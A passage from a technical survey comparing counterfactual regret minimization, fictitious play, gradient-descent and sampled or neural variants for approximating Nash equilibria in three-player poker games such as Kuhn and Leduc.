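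Regret matching also did well in *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021), which used two-player games built to be as hard as possible for a different algorithm. All of these games had a pure equilibrium, and regret matching always found one. Fictitious play came close, with a median gap of about 0.001.

These comparisons come from few independent sources. Ganzfried did his alone, and Wenhan Huang and Xiaotie Deng co-wrote both the survey and the gradient descent paper with Wang. Their two papers reached opposite conclusions about regret matching, which suggests that the number of players, the number of iterations and the details of the code matter at least as much as the choice between the two algorithms.

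## Experiments on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker

Unlike the random matrix games, three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker have hidden cards and repeated decisions, but a program can still compute the equilibrium gap exactly.

Abou Risk and Szafron published the first results in 2010. They ran CFR for 100 million iterations on each game, then held two players' strategies fixed while CFR searched for the third player's best response. In Kuhn poker, CFR came close to equilibrium, and no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips per hand by deviating. In Leduc poker, the three players could gain 0.119, 0.130 and 0.111, so the largest gain was 29 times as large as in Kuhn. They concluded that CFR does not find an equilibrium in three-player Leduc. Researchers repeated this claim for more than a decade, but it now looks wrong, or at least true only of their run.

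### Exact equilibria of Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is the better understood of the two games, partly because of CFR. Szafron and colleagues ran a sampled version of CFR with different random seeds, looked for patterns in the solutions, and proved that a family of similar strategy profiles are equilibria. In all of them, player 1 always checks at the start. Player 3, who acts last, wins between 1/24 and 5/96 of a chip per hand on average, and the other two lose.

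Player 2 loses 1/48 of a chip, or 0.0208, in every equilibrium of the family, but 0.0419, about twice as much, in Abou Risk and Szafron's 2010 table. The table's other two payoffs are also about double those of one equilibrium in the family, in which player 2 bets a weak card about 15% of the time. The table therefore probably counts in half-chips, which would make the true gap for Kuhn poker about 0.0022 chips. If the Leduc table also uses half-chips, its largest gain is 0.065 chips instead of 0.130, which is still a large error.

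A general-purpose solver can now find an equilibrium of this game without such analysis. In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) wrote the equilibrium conditions as equations and inequalities that contain products of variables, and gave them to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi solved the game in 2.47 seconds once he had removed obviously bad actions, such as calling with the lowest card, but could not solve the full game in 24 hours. In 2026, Ganzfried worked out finite limits for the auxiliary variables in these equations. Gurobi then solved the full game in 0.6 to 16 seconds, depending on which limits he used, but found no solution in 300 seconds without them.

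The improved solver failed after eight hours on the next size up, Kuhn poker with five cards, and Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve it. *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards* (Billingham, 2018) gives good numerical solutions for decks of up to ten cards. Billingham replaced the abrupt switch from one best action to another with a smooth curve, solved the resulting equations, and tracked how the solution changed as he varied the size of the starting pot.

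His results suggest that the four-card game is an odd benchmark. Its equilibrium payoffs can vary continuously at only four pot sizes, and player 2 can move chips from player 1 to player 3 only because the usual pot of three chips happens to be one of them. With more than five cards, players also bet middling cards as a bluff against one opponent and for value against the other. The four-card game lacks such bets, which can exist only with three or more players, so larger decks are a better test of a multiplayer algorithm.

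### A second look at Leduc poker

MacQueen and Wright tested three-player Leduc again in 2023 with the same eight-card deck. They ran CFR+ many times from different random starting strategies, and the equilibrium gap was never above 0.013. The gap for vanilla CFR was at most 0.017. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) notes the conflict with the 2010 result and reports a gap of 0.004 for CFR+ when the players update in turn. Versions of the algorithm tuned with machine learning had even smaller gaps.

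None of this explains what went wrong in Abou Risk and Szafron's 2010 experiment. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) ran vanilla CFR for 500 iterations and reached a NashConv of 0.194 in three-player Leduc, compared with 0.064 in the two-player game. Abou Risk and Szafron's three gains add up to 0.360 after 100 million iterations, or 0.180 if their table counts in half-chips. Either way, their run did little or no better than the 500-iteration one.

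Their program may have had an error, but the length of the run may also have hurt the results. In *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create a Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agent*, Abou Risk (2009) writes that his group used 100 million iterations for two-player hold 'em and that he saw no penalty for running CFR longer than necessary. That assumption is reasonable with two players, where more iterations keep tightening the bound on the gap, but with three players they can make the strategies worse.

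### Kuhn poker with five and six cards

Ganzfried (2026) compared vanilla CFR, fictitious play and projected exploitability descent on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards (60 information sets and 1,501 nodes) and six cards (72 information sets and 3,001 nodes). Each algorithm started from uniform strategies and ran for 20,000 iterations. He evaluated the average strategies of CFR and fictitious play, and the current strategies of the descent method, which does no averaging.

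Projected exploitability descent, the game-tree version of gradient descent on NashConv, stores the probability of every sequence of each player's own actions. For example, if player 1 checks with a king 60% of the time, the probabilities of "check, then fold" and "check, then call" in reply to the same bet must add up to 0.6. The gradients are easy to calculate because each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own sequence probabilities.

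As in the matrix version, each iteration finds every player's best response, holds it fixed, and moves all the probabilities a short way in the direction that reduces NashConv. The new values usually violate the constraints linking them, so the program replaces them with the closest set of valid probabilities, a step called projection.

In the coin game from earlier, players 1 and 2 always choose heads, player 3 flips a fair coin, and NashConv is 0.5. Player 3 loses one chip by choosing tails and none by choosing heads, so with a step size of 0.05, the program's first step lowers the probability of tails from 0.5 to 0.45 and leaves heads at 0.5. These add up to 0.95, so the program replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities, 0.525 for heads and 0.475 for tails. NashConv falls to 0.475. Players 1 and 2 keep choosing heads, because if either chose tails slightly more often, that player's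 possible gain from deviating would rise by as much as player 3's fell. After 20 such steps, everyone chooses heads, which is an equilibrium.

Unlike the softmax function that Wang and colleagues used for matrix games, the projection can set a probability to exactly zero, and equilibria in Kuhn poker contain many zeros.

Ganzfried judged the results by the largest gain, $\varepsilon$, but obtained better results by minimising the sum of the gains. In the five-card game, descent on the sum ended with $\varepsilon = 0.0016$, while descent on $\varepsilon$ ended with 0.0236. The largest gain belongs to one player at a time, so a step that reduces it does not account for the other players' gains, whereas the sum includes every player's gain at every step.

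In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for the first several hundred iterations and then became much worse. Fictitious play also improved quickly, but its gap kept swinging up and down. Descent was slower at first but improved almost without interruption. By the end, descent and fictitious play had similar values of $\varepsilon$, but descent had a clearly smaller NashConv.

In the six-card game, both older algorithms beat descent throughout the run. Fictitious play finished ahead of CFR on both measures with both decks. It also fluctuated less between iterations and took less time.

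Ganzfried then ran fictitious play or CFR for 100, 500 or 1,000 iterations and started descent from the profile with the smallest $\varepsilon$ found in that run. Fictitious play gave the better starting point in every comparison. After 1,000 iterations of fictitious play, descent reduced both $\varepsilon$ and NashConv to well below 0.0001, closer to equilibrium than any of the three methods got alone.

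This resembles the results of restarts in matrix games, where the starting point mattered more than the choice between fictitious play and CFR. Descent can get stuck in a local minimum of NashConv, and fictitious play probably helps by moving the strategies to a region from which descent leads to an equilibrium.

The experiment covers only two sizes of one toy game, starting from one profile, and tests only vanilla CFR. CFR+ gives later iterations more weight in the average, which might have prevented some of the decline. Ganzfried considers three-player Leduc too large for his current method because the payoffs for every combination of action sequences do not fit in memory.

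### Why average strategies can get worse

With two players, the average regrets add up to NashConv, as the convergence proof for CFR showed. With more players, the sum has an extra part. Let $b_i$ be player $i$'s best response to the others' averages. In a zero-sum game with any number of players,

$$\text{NashConv}(\bar\sigma^T) \le \sum_i \frac{R_i^T}{T} + \sum_i \left[u_i(b_i, \bar\sigma_{-i}^T) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b_i, \sigma_{-i}^t)\right].$$

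The terms with $R_i^T$ are the regret part, which CFR drives toward zero. The terms in brackets are the correlation part, which compares what $b_i$ earns when the opponents play their average strategies independently with what it would have earned against the strategies they actually used together. These payoffs are equal with one opponent but can differ with two or more, and CFR does not guarantee that the difference shrinks.

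The earlier game with Safe and Bet shows how the gap can grow. Suppose players 2 and 3 both choose A for 1,000 rounds and then both choose B for the next 1,000, while player 1 always plays Safe. As before, nobody has any regret. After 1,000 rounds, the average strategies are an exact equilibrium. After 2,000, players 2 and 3 each average half A and half B, as in the alternating version, and the gap is again 0.25 because the average of the two equilibria is not an equilibrium.

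CFR's results with five cards fit this pattern. Early in a run, the regret part is large and falls quickly, which reduces the gap. Once the regret part is small, the correlation part dominates and can rise if the players' strategies keep changing together. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Ganzfried did not measure the two parts separately.

Fictitious play has a more direct reason to fluctuate, because its players choose the same best response for many rounds in a row. If a player repeats one response for 100 rounds after iteration 1,000, those rounds make up 9% of that player's average strategy, which may be enough to overshoot the equilibrium and change the other players' best responses.

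Keeping the best profile from the run, as Ganzfried did before switching to descent, avoids the worst of this in small games. In full-size poker, nobody can compute the gap, so a programmer can't directly tell whether running CFR for longer has improved or worsened the result.

### Poker as a sum of two-player games

A small gap would matter less if it had little effect on how a strategy performs against new opponents. MacQueen and Wright call the possible loss a strategy's vulnerability. For player $i$ and a set $S'_{-i}$ of strategies that the opponents might use, it is

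$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma, S'_{-i}) = u_i(\sigma) - \min_{\sigma'_{-i} \in S'_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma'_{-i}).$$

A player's vulnerability is its payoff in self-play minus its lowest payoff against any opponents in the set. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is not vulnerable to any opponent.

MacQueen and Wright looked for multiplayer games that come close to this. They started with constant-sum polymatrix games, which are sums of two-player games that each have a fixed total payoff. The correlation part disappears in these games. If self-play reaches an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium, the $n$ players' separate average strategies form an $n\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, so CFR's guarantee holds again.

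An equilibrium strategy can still be vulnerable in such a game. In one example, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. Player 0 always gets 0 by defending and loses $\beta$ to each attacker by relaxing. If player 1 attacks player 0 while player 2 attacks player 1, player 2 wins $\beta$ from player 1, and the same holds with their roles swapped. If players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes, no player gains by switching alone, because an attacker who switched to player 0 would win $\beta$ from player 0 and lose $\beta$ to the other attacker. But if both switch to player 0 at once, player 0 loses $2\beta$.

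This happens because player 0's strategy relies on players 1 and 2 keeping each other occupied. Taken alone, the game between players 0 and 1 is not in equilibrium, since player 1 would gain $\beta$ by attacking. MacQueen and Wright therefore use two numbers. The first, $\delta$, is the largest error in any player's payoff when a sum of two-player games replaces the real game. The second, $\gamma$, is the most that any player could gain in one of those two-player games considered alone. With $n$ players, vulnerability is then at most

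$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

Poker is not exactly a sum of two-player games. A bluff against two opponents wins only if both fold, so its payoff depends on their actions jointly. However, the game only needs to be close to such a sum for the strategies that players actually use. MacQueen and Wright describe a small card game that cannot be written as a sum of two-player games because players with good cards may fold them. Folding a good card is a dominated action, and removing it makes the game an exact sum.

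To test this on three-player Leduc, they trained CFR+ 30 times from random starting strategies, then used gradient descent to fit two-player games to the payoffs that these strategies earn against each other. They repeated this procedure 30 times. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which limits vulnerability to about 0.026 chips per hand. The actual vulnerability was roughly 0.01, about 2.5 times smaller than this limit. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher in a simplified version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players trained separately often misunderstand each other.

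In three-player Leduc, strategies from separate CFR+ runs perform almost as well when combined as strategies from the same run, so incompatibility between equilibria does little harm. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that the same is true of hold 'em and that this explains why CFR produces strong strategies for it, but the game is too large for them to check.

The result covers only opponents who also learned with CFR+. Two people who cooperate against the program, or who play badly, could take it far from the strategies in the test. The theory applies to algorithms that keep regret low, so it does not automatically extend to fictitious play, which can have high regret even when its average strategies converge.

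### An equilibrium strategy against student programs

In 2018, Ganzfried and colleagues ran a Kuhn poker contest in which they had to choose one equilibrium from an infinite family to play against opponents who would not be using that family. They followed a recommendation by Szafron and colleagues, who had worked out which strategies guarantee the best payoff if the other players use any equilibrium in the family. Under this recommendation, player 2 bets the two weakest cards equally often, and player 3 never bets the weakest card after two checks.

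This still leaves player 2 a range of strategies, so Ganzfried and colleagues entered one from each end. One never bets the weak cards, and the other bets each of them a quarter of the time. Both finished first with almost identical scores, so the choice of equilibrium made little difference here.

Every group of three programs played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards across seating orders to reduce the effect of luck. Each program played about 8.1 million hands. The equilibrium strategy won about 0.035 chips per hand and the runner-up about 0.031. The weakest program lost about 0.12.

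The margin over the runner-up, 0.003 chips per hand, is about the size of the equilibrium gap that CFR reached in this game. An error of that size could change the order of the best programs, but it is much smaller than the mistakes of the weakest ones. The contest did not include strategies with known gaps, so its results don't show how much a larger gap reduces winnings in practice.

The published scores are also inconsistent. Three-player Kuhn poker is zero-sum, but the eleven totals add up to about $-177{,}000$ chips, far more than rounding can explain. This discrepancy is larger than the 27,000-chip gap between first and second place, so the equilibrium strategy's lead is less certain than the ranking suggests.

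## How Monte Carlo sampling changes each algorithm

Most of the comparisons so far used games small enough to traverse in full on every iteration. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues found that vanilla CFR covered roughly a million nodes per second on four games with 22 to 98 million nodes. At that speed, one pass through the simplified two-player limit hold'em game that Zinkevich and colleagues solved, which has $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states, would take about 19 days.

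Monte Carlo sampling visits a random part of the game tree on each iteration and estimates the rest. CFR adapts to this easily because it only adds and averages values, and random errors in a sum tend to cancel. Fictitious play picks the action with the highest value, and errors in the estimates can make it pick the wrong one.

### Monte Carlo CFR

In Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR), the program draws a random set $Q$ of the game's endings on each iteration and updates only the information sets that lead to them. Write $q(z)$ for the probability that $Q$ contains the ending $z$. Lanctot and colleagues replace the counterfactual value with a sampled version:

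$$\tilde v_i^\sigma(I, a) = \sum_{z \in Q \text{ after } (I,a)} \frac{1}{q(z)}\; \pi_{-i}^\sigma(h_z)\; p^\sigma(z \mid h_z, a)\; u_i(z).$$

Here $h_z$ is the node of $I$ on the way to $z$, and $p^\sigma(z \mid h_z, a)$ is the probability that play continues from there to $z$ once player $i$ takes action $a$. The sum equals the ordinary counterfactual value if we drop the factor $1/q(z)$ and include every ending.

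Dividing by $q(z)$ makes the estimate unbiased, or right on average. An ending contributes its term divided by $q(z)$ in a fraction $q(z)$ of iterations and nothing in the others, so its average contribution is the term itself. This works for any sampling scheme that gives every relevant ending some chance of appearing.

Three sampling schemes are common. In chance sampling, which Zinkevich and colleagues used, the program deals one set of cards and follows every action. In external sampling, it also draws a single action for each opponent but follows every action of the player whose regrets it is updating. In outcome sampling, it plays out a single hand.

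In the earlier Kuhn poker example, player 1 held the king and had checked, player 2 had bet and player 3 had folded. On the first iteration, when everyone chooses at random, calling had a counterfactual value of $\tfrac{8}{96}$, or 0.083 chips. Suppose the program uses outcome sampling and also picks each action half the time. It samples each deal that fits this situation, followed by the four actions ending in the call, with probability $\tfrac{1}{24} \times \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{384}$. For each such deal, the probability that chance and the opponents lead to the decision is $\tfrac{1}{96}$, so the program multiplies the payoff by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 4. It records 12 when the call wins three chips, $-8$ when the call loses two, and 0 in the 63 out of 64 iterations that don't end this way. The average is $(4 \times 12 - 2 \times 8)/384 = 0.083$, which equals the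 exact value.

The table below compares the schemes on this one decision. The node counts are averages for one traversal that updates player 1.

| Method | What it samples | Nodes visited | Recorded values for calling | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla CFR | nothing | 601 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Chance sampling | cards | 26 | 0.75, $-0.5$ or 0 | 0.33 |
| External sampling | cards, opponents' actions | 10 | 3, $-2$ or 0 | 0.67 |
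| Outcome sampling | everything | 5.5 | 12, $-8$ or 0 | 1.35 |

Sampling is pointless in a game this small, but it saves more work as the tree grows. When two players make about the same number of decisions, an external-sampling traversal visits roughly the square root of the number of nodes in the tree. For the simplified hold'em game, that is about 1.3 million nodes, which takes roughly a second, compared with 19 days for a full traversal. When three players share the decisions equally, a traversal for one of them visits about the cube root of the number of nodes.

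Outcome sampling needs the least computation per iteration. If the program draws the opponents' actions from their own strategies, their probabilities cancel in the formula, so a player can learn from playing hands without knowing how the opponents choose. But the weights on sampled hands can become very large. If a player's strategy always takes one of two actions, and the program samples both equally often, a hand with ten such decisions can get a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

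Lanctot and colleagues proved that regret still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ with high probability under both schemes, though the bound for outcome sampling is much weaker in long games. In *Regret Minimization in Games*, Gibson (2014) found that the last step of the proof relied on a false inequality. His corrected bound has a larger constant but the same rate. As with vanilla CFR, these bounds guarantee an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games.

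### How much time sampling saves

Lanctot and colleagues tested the two new schemes on four two-player zero-sum games. One-card poker is Kuhn poker with a 500-card deck. In their version of Goofspiel, players make secret bids with cards numbered 1 to 7 and learn only who won each bid. In latent tic-tac-toe, a player sees the opponent's move only after making their own next move. Princess and Monster is a chase on a small grid where neither player can see the other. The table gives the size of each game and the average time per iteration.

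| Game | Nodes | Information sets | Vanilla CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 22.4 million | 2,000 | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel | 98.3 million | 3.3 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 70.4 million | 16.0 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 million | 20,000 | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

Sampled iterations are less accurate, so the methods are compared fairly by how close they get to equilibrium after visiting the same number of nodes. In Goofspiel, both sampled versions brought NashConv below 0.5 within a few million nodes, while vanilla CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat vanilla CFR in all four games, by a wide margin in every game except latent tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than vanilla CFR in latent tic-tac-toe.

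Vanilla CFR was a strong competitor because it skipped any part of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never reached. In latent tic-tac-toe, this cut an iteration from 142 million node visits to as few as 5 million.

MCCFR made CFR practical for full-size poker. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that variants of MCCFR computed the blueprints (full-game strategies prepared in advance) for Brown and Sandholm's superhuman poker programs, Libratus (two-player) and Pluribus (six-player).

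### Sampled CFR with three players

With more than two players, sampling makes it harder to weight the average strategy by the player's own probability of reaching each information set. With two players, external sampling produces these weights automatically. While updating player 1, the program follows all of player 1's actions and samples player 2's, so it visits each of player 2's information sets about as often as the cards and player 2's own actions lead there. It can therefore add player 2's current strategy to the running sum on each visit without computing a weight.

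With three players, these visits also depend on player 3's sampled actions, and the weights would be wrong because player 3's strategy changes between iterations. Gibson therefore updates the average in a separate walk through the tree, which he runs on only one iteration in a thousand to save time. The longer version of *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* offers a simpler approximation. When the program visits an information set, it counts the current strategy once for every iteration since the last visit. The resulting average is inexact but works well in practice.

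Gibson also tried using the latest strategy instead of the average. In three-player limit hold'em, the average strategy won 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand against his group's earlier programs after 20 days of computation. The latest strategy won more after five days.

He also compared sampling schemes in three-player limit hold'em, running each on 48 processors and testing the results against the same earlier programs. The schemes ranked very differently than in the two-player game. Public chance sampling, which draws only the shared cards and handles all the private hands together, was the fastest scheme in two-player limit hold'em but had the worst result with three players, losing 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand after 96 hours. It follows every betting sequence on each iteration, and a third player adds many more sequences.

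External sampling, average strategy sampling and Pure CFR, which all sample the opponents' actions, gave the best results. Average strategy sampling also skips some of the player's own actions, mostly those the player's average strategy rarely uses. Pure CFR, which Tammelin proposed, samples one action for every player at each decision. The payoffs are then whole numbers, so the program can store integers and use half the memory.

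This experiment measured winnings, not the equilibrium gap, and the Pure CFR program was better optimised than the others. Still, it suggests that results about sampling schemes in two-player games may not hold in three-player games.

### Reducing the noise with baselines

Gibson proved that the bound on a player's regret depends on the variance of the estimated values, so lower-variance estimates should reduce the number of iterations needed. Outcome sampling has high variance partly because it records zero for every action it doesn't sample.

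One remedy, which Gibson calls probing, plays out a single random hand after each skipped action and records the result instead of zero. Probing cut the average variance from 0.295 to 0.133 in six-card Goofspiel. Given equal computing time, it also reduced exploitability by 31% in seven-card Goofspiel, 10% in the dice game Bluff and 18% in a simplified version of two-player limit hold'em.

Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, made a much larger improvement by using a baseline, which is a guess at each action's value. Suppose the program tries action $a$ with probability $\xi(a)$ and then observes the value $\hat u(a)$. With a baseline $b(a)$, it records

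$$\hat u^b(a) = \begin{cases} b(a) + \dfrac{\hat u(a) - b(a)}{\xi(a)} & \text{if it tried } a,\\[2mm] b(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an action is worth 3 chips and the program tries it half the time. Without a baseline, it records 6 when it tries the action and 0 when it doesn't. With a baseline of 2.5, it records 3.5 or 2.5. With a perfect baseline of 3, it always records 3. The average is 3 in every case. Even a bad baseline leaves the estimate unbiased, although a very bad one can increase the variance.

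Schmid and colleagues use a running average of an action's past estimates as its baseline, giving recent estimates more weight. They also pass the improved estimates up the tree, so an earlier decision benefits from the baselines at later ones. The gain was small unless they did both and kept a separate baseline for each action.

In tests on two-player Leduc poker with six cards, the variance fell by a factor of about 1,000. After a million iterations, the version with baselines and the CFR+ changes reached an exploitability that plain MCCFR needed about 250 times as many iterations to match. It was also nearly as good by then as a version that used the true values as baselines. *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019) extends the idea with a baseline that predicts each action's value under the players' next strategies.

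CFR+ had previously not worked well with sampling. In the Leduc experiments, sampled CFR+ was about as good as plain MCCFR for the first million iterations, then fell behind, probably because CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero. It keeps random errors that push a regret up but erases the part of any error that pushes a regret below zero. The errors therefore no longer cancel, and useless actions can build up positive regret. Fictitious play has a similar problem because it also treats high and low errors differently.

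### Why sampling is harder for fictitious play

Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 0.1, and a fictitious-play program estimates each from one sample with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two samples averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. If the errors are normally distributed, the program picks the worse action with probability $\Phi(-0.1/1.41) \approx 0.47$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Reducing this probability to 5% would take about 540 samples of each action.

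The program would also be too optimistic. The higher of the two samples averages 0.62, but the action that produced it is worth 0.05 on average. In a game tree, this overestimate becomes part of the value of every earlier action that leads here, so the program overrates those too. CFR avoids this error because it averages the two estimates using the current strategy, which it chose before drawing the samples. An unbiased estimate at one decision therefore stays unbiased all the way up the tree.

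MCCFR also needs many samples to tell the actions apart, but it can collect them over many iterations. If it samples each action once per iteration, its regret table holds the sum of 540 samples per action after 540 iterations. A fictitious-play program that discarded its samples after each iteration would need 540 samples per action on every iteration to choose as reliably.

Averaging many best responses does not solve the problem either. Gemp and colleagues give an example where player 2 chooses each column half the time, and player 1 has these payoffs:

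| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | $-2$ |
| Bottom | $-2$ | 1 |

Top is the best response, since Middle and Bottom lose half a point on average. But a program that draws one of player 2's actions and responds to that will choose Middle if it draws Left and Bottom if it draws Right, so it never chooses Top, however many times it repeats this. To find Top, it has to average the payoffs before choosing.

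Gemp and colleagues reduce this bias with a soft best response, which gives better actions more probability without ruling out the others. At a moderate setting, Top gets 26% of the probability, and Middle and Bottom get 37% each. More randomness would raise Top's probability slightly, but only by pushing all three actions toward equal probability.

### Fictitious self-play

Heinrich and colleagues addressed this problem with fictitious self-play (FSP), which replaces both steps of their full-tree method, XFP, with machine learning. FSP finds best responses by reinforcement learning, or learning through trial and error which actions bring higher rewards. It finds average strategies by supervised learning, or fitting a model to examples of the player's own past actions.

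FSP relies on a 2006 result by David Leslie and Edmund Collins. They showed that fictitious play with approximate best responses still converges in two-player zero-sum games and potential games, provided that the errors shrink to zero over time.

On each iteration, the players play a few hands using a mixture of their average strategies and their latest best responses. Each player stores the hands in two memories, one for learning how to respond to the opponent and one for recording their own best-response play.

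The program uses the first memory to estimate the value of each action at each information set. Heinrich and colleagues did this with fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly updates an action's estimated value to the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the best next action. Some bias remains because the update still chooses a maximum, but the program never relies on a single sample, since it replays many stored hands and keeps its estimates from one iteration to the next.

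Keeping old estimates makes sense because the average strategy changes slowly. Heinrich and colleagues proved that if a strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the current average, it is within $\varepsilon + \alpha(\bar R - \varepsilon)$ of the best response to the next one, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\bar R$ is the range of payoffs. In two-player Leduc poker, a player can win or lose at most 13 chips, so $\bar R = 26$. At iteration 1,000, an old best response can get worse by at most about 0.026 chips per iteration, which is all the learner has to make up.

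The program uses the second memory to count how often the player took each action at each information set. These counts give the correct average strategy without XFP's weighting formula, because a best response that never reaches an information set adds nothing to the counts there.

Heinrich and colleagues ran FSP and XFP for 300 seconds each. In two-player Leduc, XFP was clearly better with six cards, but with 60 cards it learned more slowly than FSP. XFP's work per iteration grows with the square of the number of cards. FSP works with information sets, and their number grows only in proportion to the number of cards.

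Both methods were also tested on the last betting round of two-player limit hold'em. This game has about 10 million states but only around 4,000 information sets, so each information set covers thousands of states. In one version, an expert player supplied realistic probabilities for the hands each player might hold. FSP's NashConv was 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP's was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. When all hands were equally likely, XFP did about as well as before, but FSP did worse. XFP spends the same computation on every state, while FSP spends most of its computation on the likely ones, so it benefits when some hands are much more common than others.

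These results are encouraging but limited. Heinrich and colleagues tuned FSP by hand on six-card Leduc, tested it only on two-player games, and compared it with XFP, not with CFR. They also left open whether a fixed amount of learning per iteration is enough to guarantee convergence.

### Which opponents to sample with three or more players

CFR and fictitious play can sample from the same history in two-player games, but they need different samples in three-player games, because CFR's updates depend on the opponents' joint play, while those of fictitious play depend on each opponent's average play separately.

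MCCFR draws the opponents' actions from their current strategies. These draws are independent within an iteration, but over many iterations the regrets reflect which strategies the opponents used at the same time. In the earlier game with Safe and Bet, players 2 and 3 alternate between (A, A) and (B, B), so their actions match in every sample and a bet never wins.

Sampled fictitious play has to draw each opponent's action separately from that opponent's average strategy, so its samples include mismatched actions. Drawing the actions separately is easy if the program stores an average strategy for every player, but it can go wrong if the program learns from stored hands. Until its memory was full, FSP learned to respond from hands in which the opponent used their latest best response. Together, these hands represent the average strategy of a single opponent, but if two opponents both used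 their latest best responses, the hands would represent their joint history. Fictitious play would then no longer treat the opponents' strategies as independent, the feature that distinguishes it from CFR.

A second opponent also makes the learning problem change faster. With a step size of 0.1, a single opponent following the new average strategy plays the old average in 90% of hands and the latest best response in 10%. With two independent opponents, both play their old averages in only 81% of hands. Exactly one plays the latest best response in 18%, and both do in 1%. For small steps, the learner therefore has about twice as much to correct per iteration as with one opponent.

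Errors in the average strategy also matter more in fictitious play than in MCCFR. In fictitious play, players respond to each other's average strategies, so a poor estimate of one player's average leads to worse best responses from the others. In MCCFR, the average strategy doesn't affect the regrets, so errors in it affect only the final output.

For these reasons, sampling seems likely to favour CFR. But none of the sampling experiments described here compares sampled CFR with sampled fictitious play at equal computation in games with three or more players. Lanctot and colleagues and Schmid and colleagues tested only versions of CFR, in two-player games. Gibson's three-player test also included only versions of CFR. Ganzfried's comparisons, in which fictitious play usually got closer to equilibrium, used exact best responses, so they don't show whether fictitious play would keep its usually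 small lead if it had to estimate best responses.

Three-player Leduc poker would be a good place to find out, with each method visiting the same number of nodes.

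## How neural networks replace the tables

Sampling makes each iteration shorter, but MCCFR still stores a row of numbers for every information set. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) uses two-player flop hold'em, a poker game that stops after the second betting round. It has over $10^9$ information sets with up to three actions each. If CFR stores two four-byte numbers per action, its table takes about 24 gigabytes. Two-player limit hold'em has over $10^{14}$ information sets, which would take 2,400 terabytes. Three-player limit hold'em has $5 \times 10^{17}$, which would take 12 million terabytes.

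With a table, a program also learns about a situation only by visiting it. Playing a pair of eights ten thousand times doesn't improve its play with a pair of sevens on the same board. Poker programmers usually deal with this by grouping similar hands, but that takes expert knowledge. It is also circular, as Brown and colleagues point out, because a good grouping depends on knowing the equilibrium strategy for each hand.

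A neural network can replace the table with a function that has adjustable weights, takes a description of an information set and outputs one number per action. The network that Brown and colleagues used takes up less than 400 kilobytes and has 98,948 weights, or about one for every 10,000 information sets in flop hold'em. It represents a card as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the rank, one for the suit and one for the card itself. Because all eights share a rank vector, what the network learns about the eight of hearts also changes its output for the eight of spades.

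These guesses about unseen situations can be poor. In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026), Brown and colleagues' Deep CFR algorithm failed to learn a coherent strategy for Leduc poker when some card combinations were left out of the training data. This is a harsh test because Leduc has so few cards that there is little to generalise from, but it shows that generalisation isn't automatic.

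### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) from the sampled method FSP. Each player has a value network $Q$, which estimates what each action will earn, and a policy network $\Pi$, which outputs the player's average strategy. Each player also has one memory per network. Training repeats four steps:

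1. Before each hand, every player picks a mode for the whole hand. With probability $\eta$ the player uses its best response, which is the action with the highest $Q$, apart from a few random actions for exploration. Otherwise it draws its actions from $\Pi$.
2. After each decision, the player stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in the memory for $Q$.
3. A player in best-response mode also stores the situation and the action in the memory for $\Pi$.
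4. At regular intervals, the player trains both networks on random samples from their memories.

For a stored situation $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next situation $s'$, the training adjusts $Q$ to reduce

$$\left(r + \max_{a'} Q'(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2,$$

where $Q'$ is an older copy of the network that the program refreshes from time to time, so that the target doesn't move with every update. For the policy network, the training reduces $-\log \Pi(s, a)$, which pushes $\Pi$ toward the frequencies with which the player's past best responses chose each action.

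Each player must keep the same mode for the whole hand. If a player could switch to best-response mode partway through, the memory would contain decisions that the best response alone would never have reached, which would distort the average.

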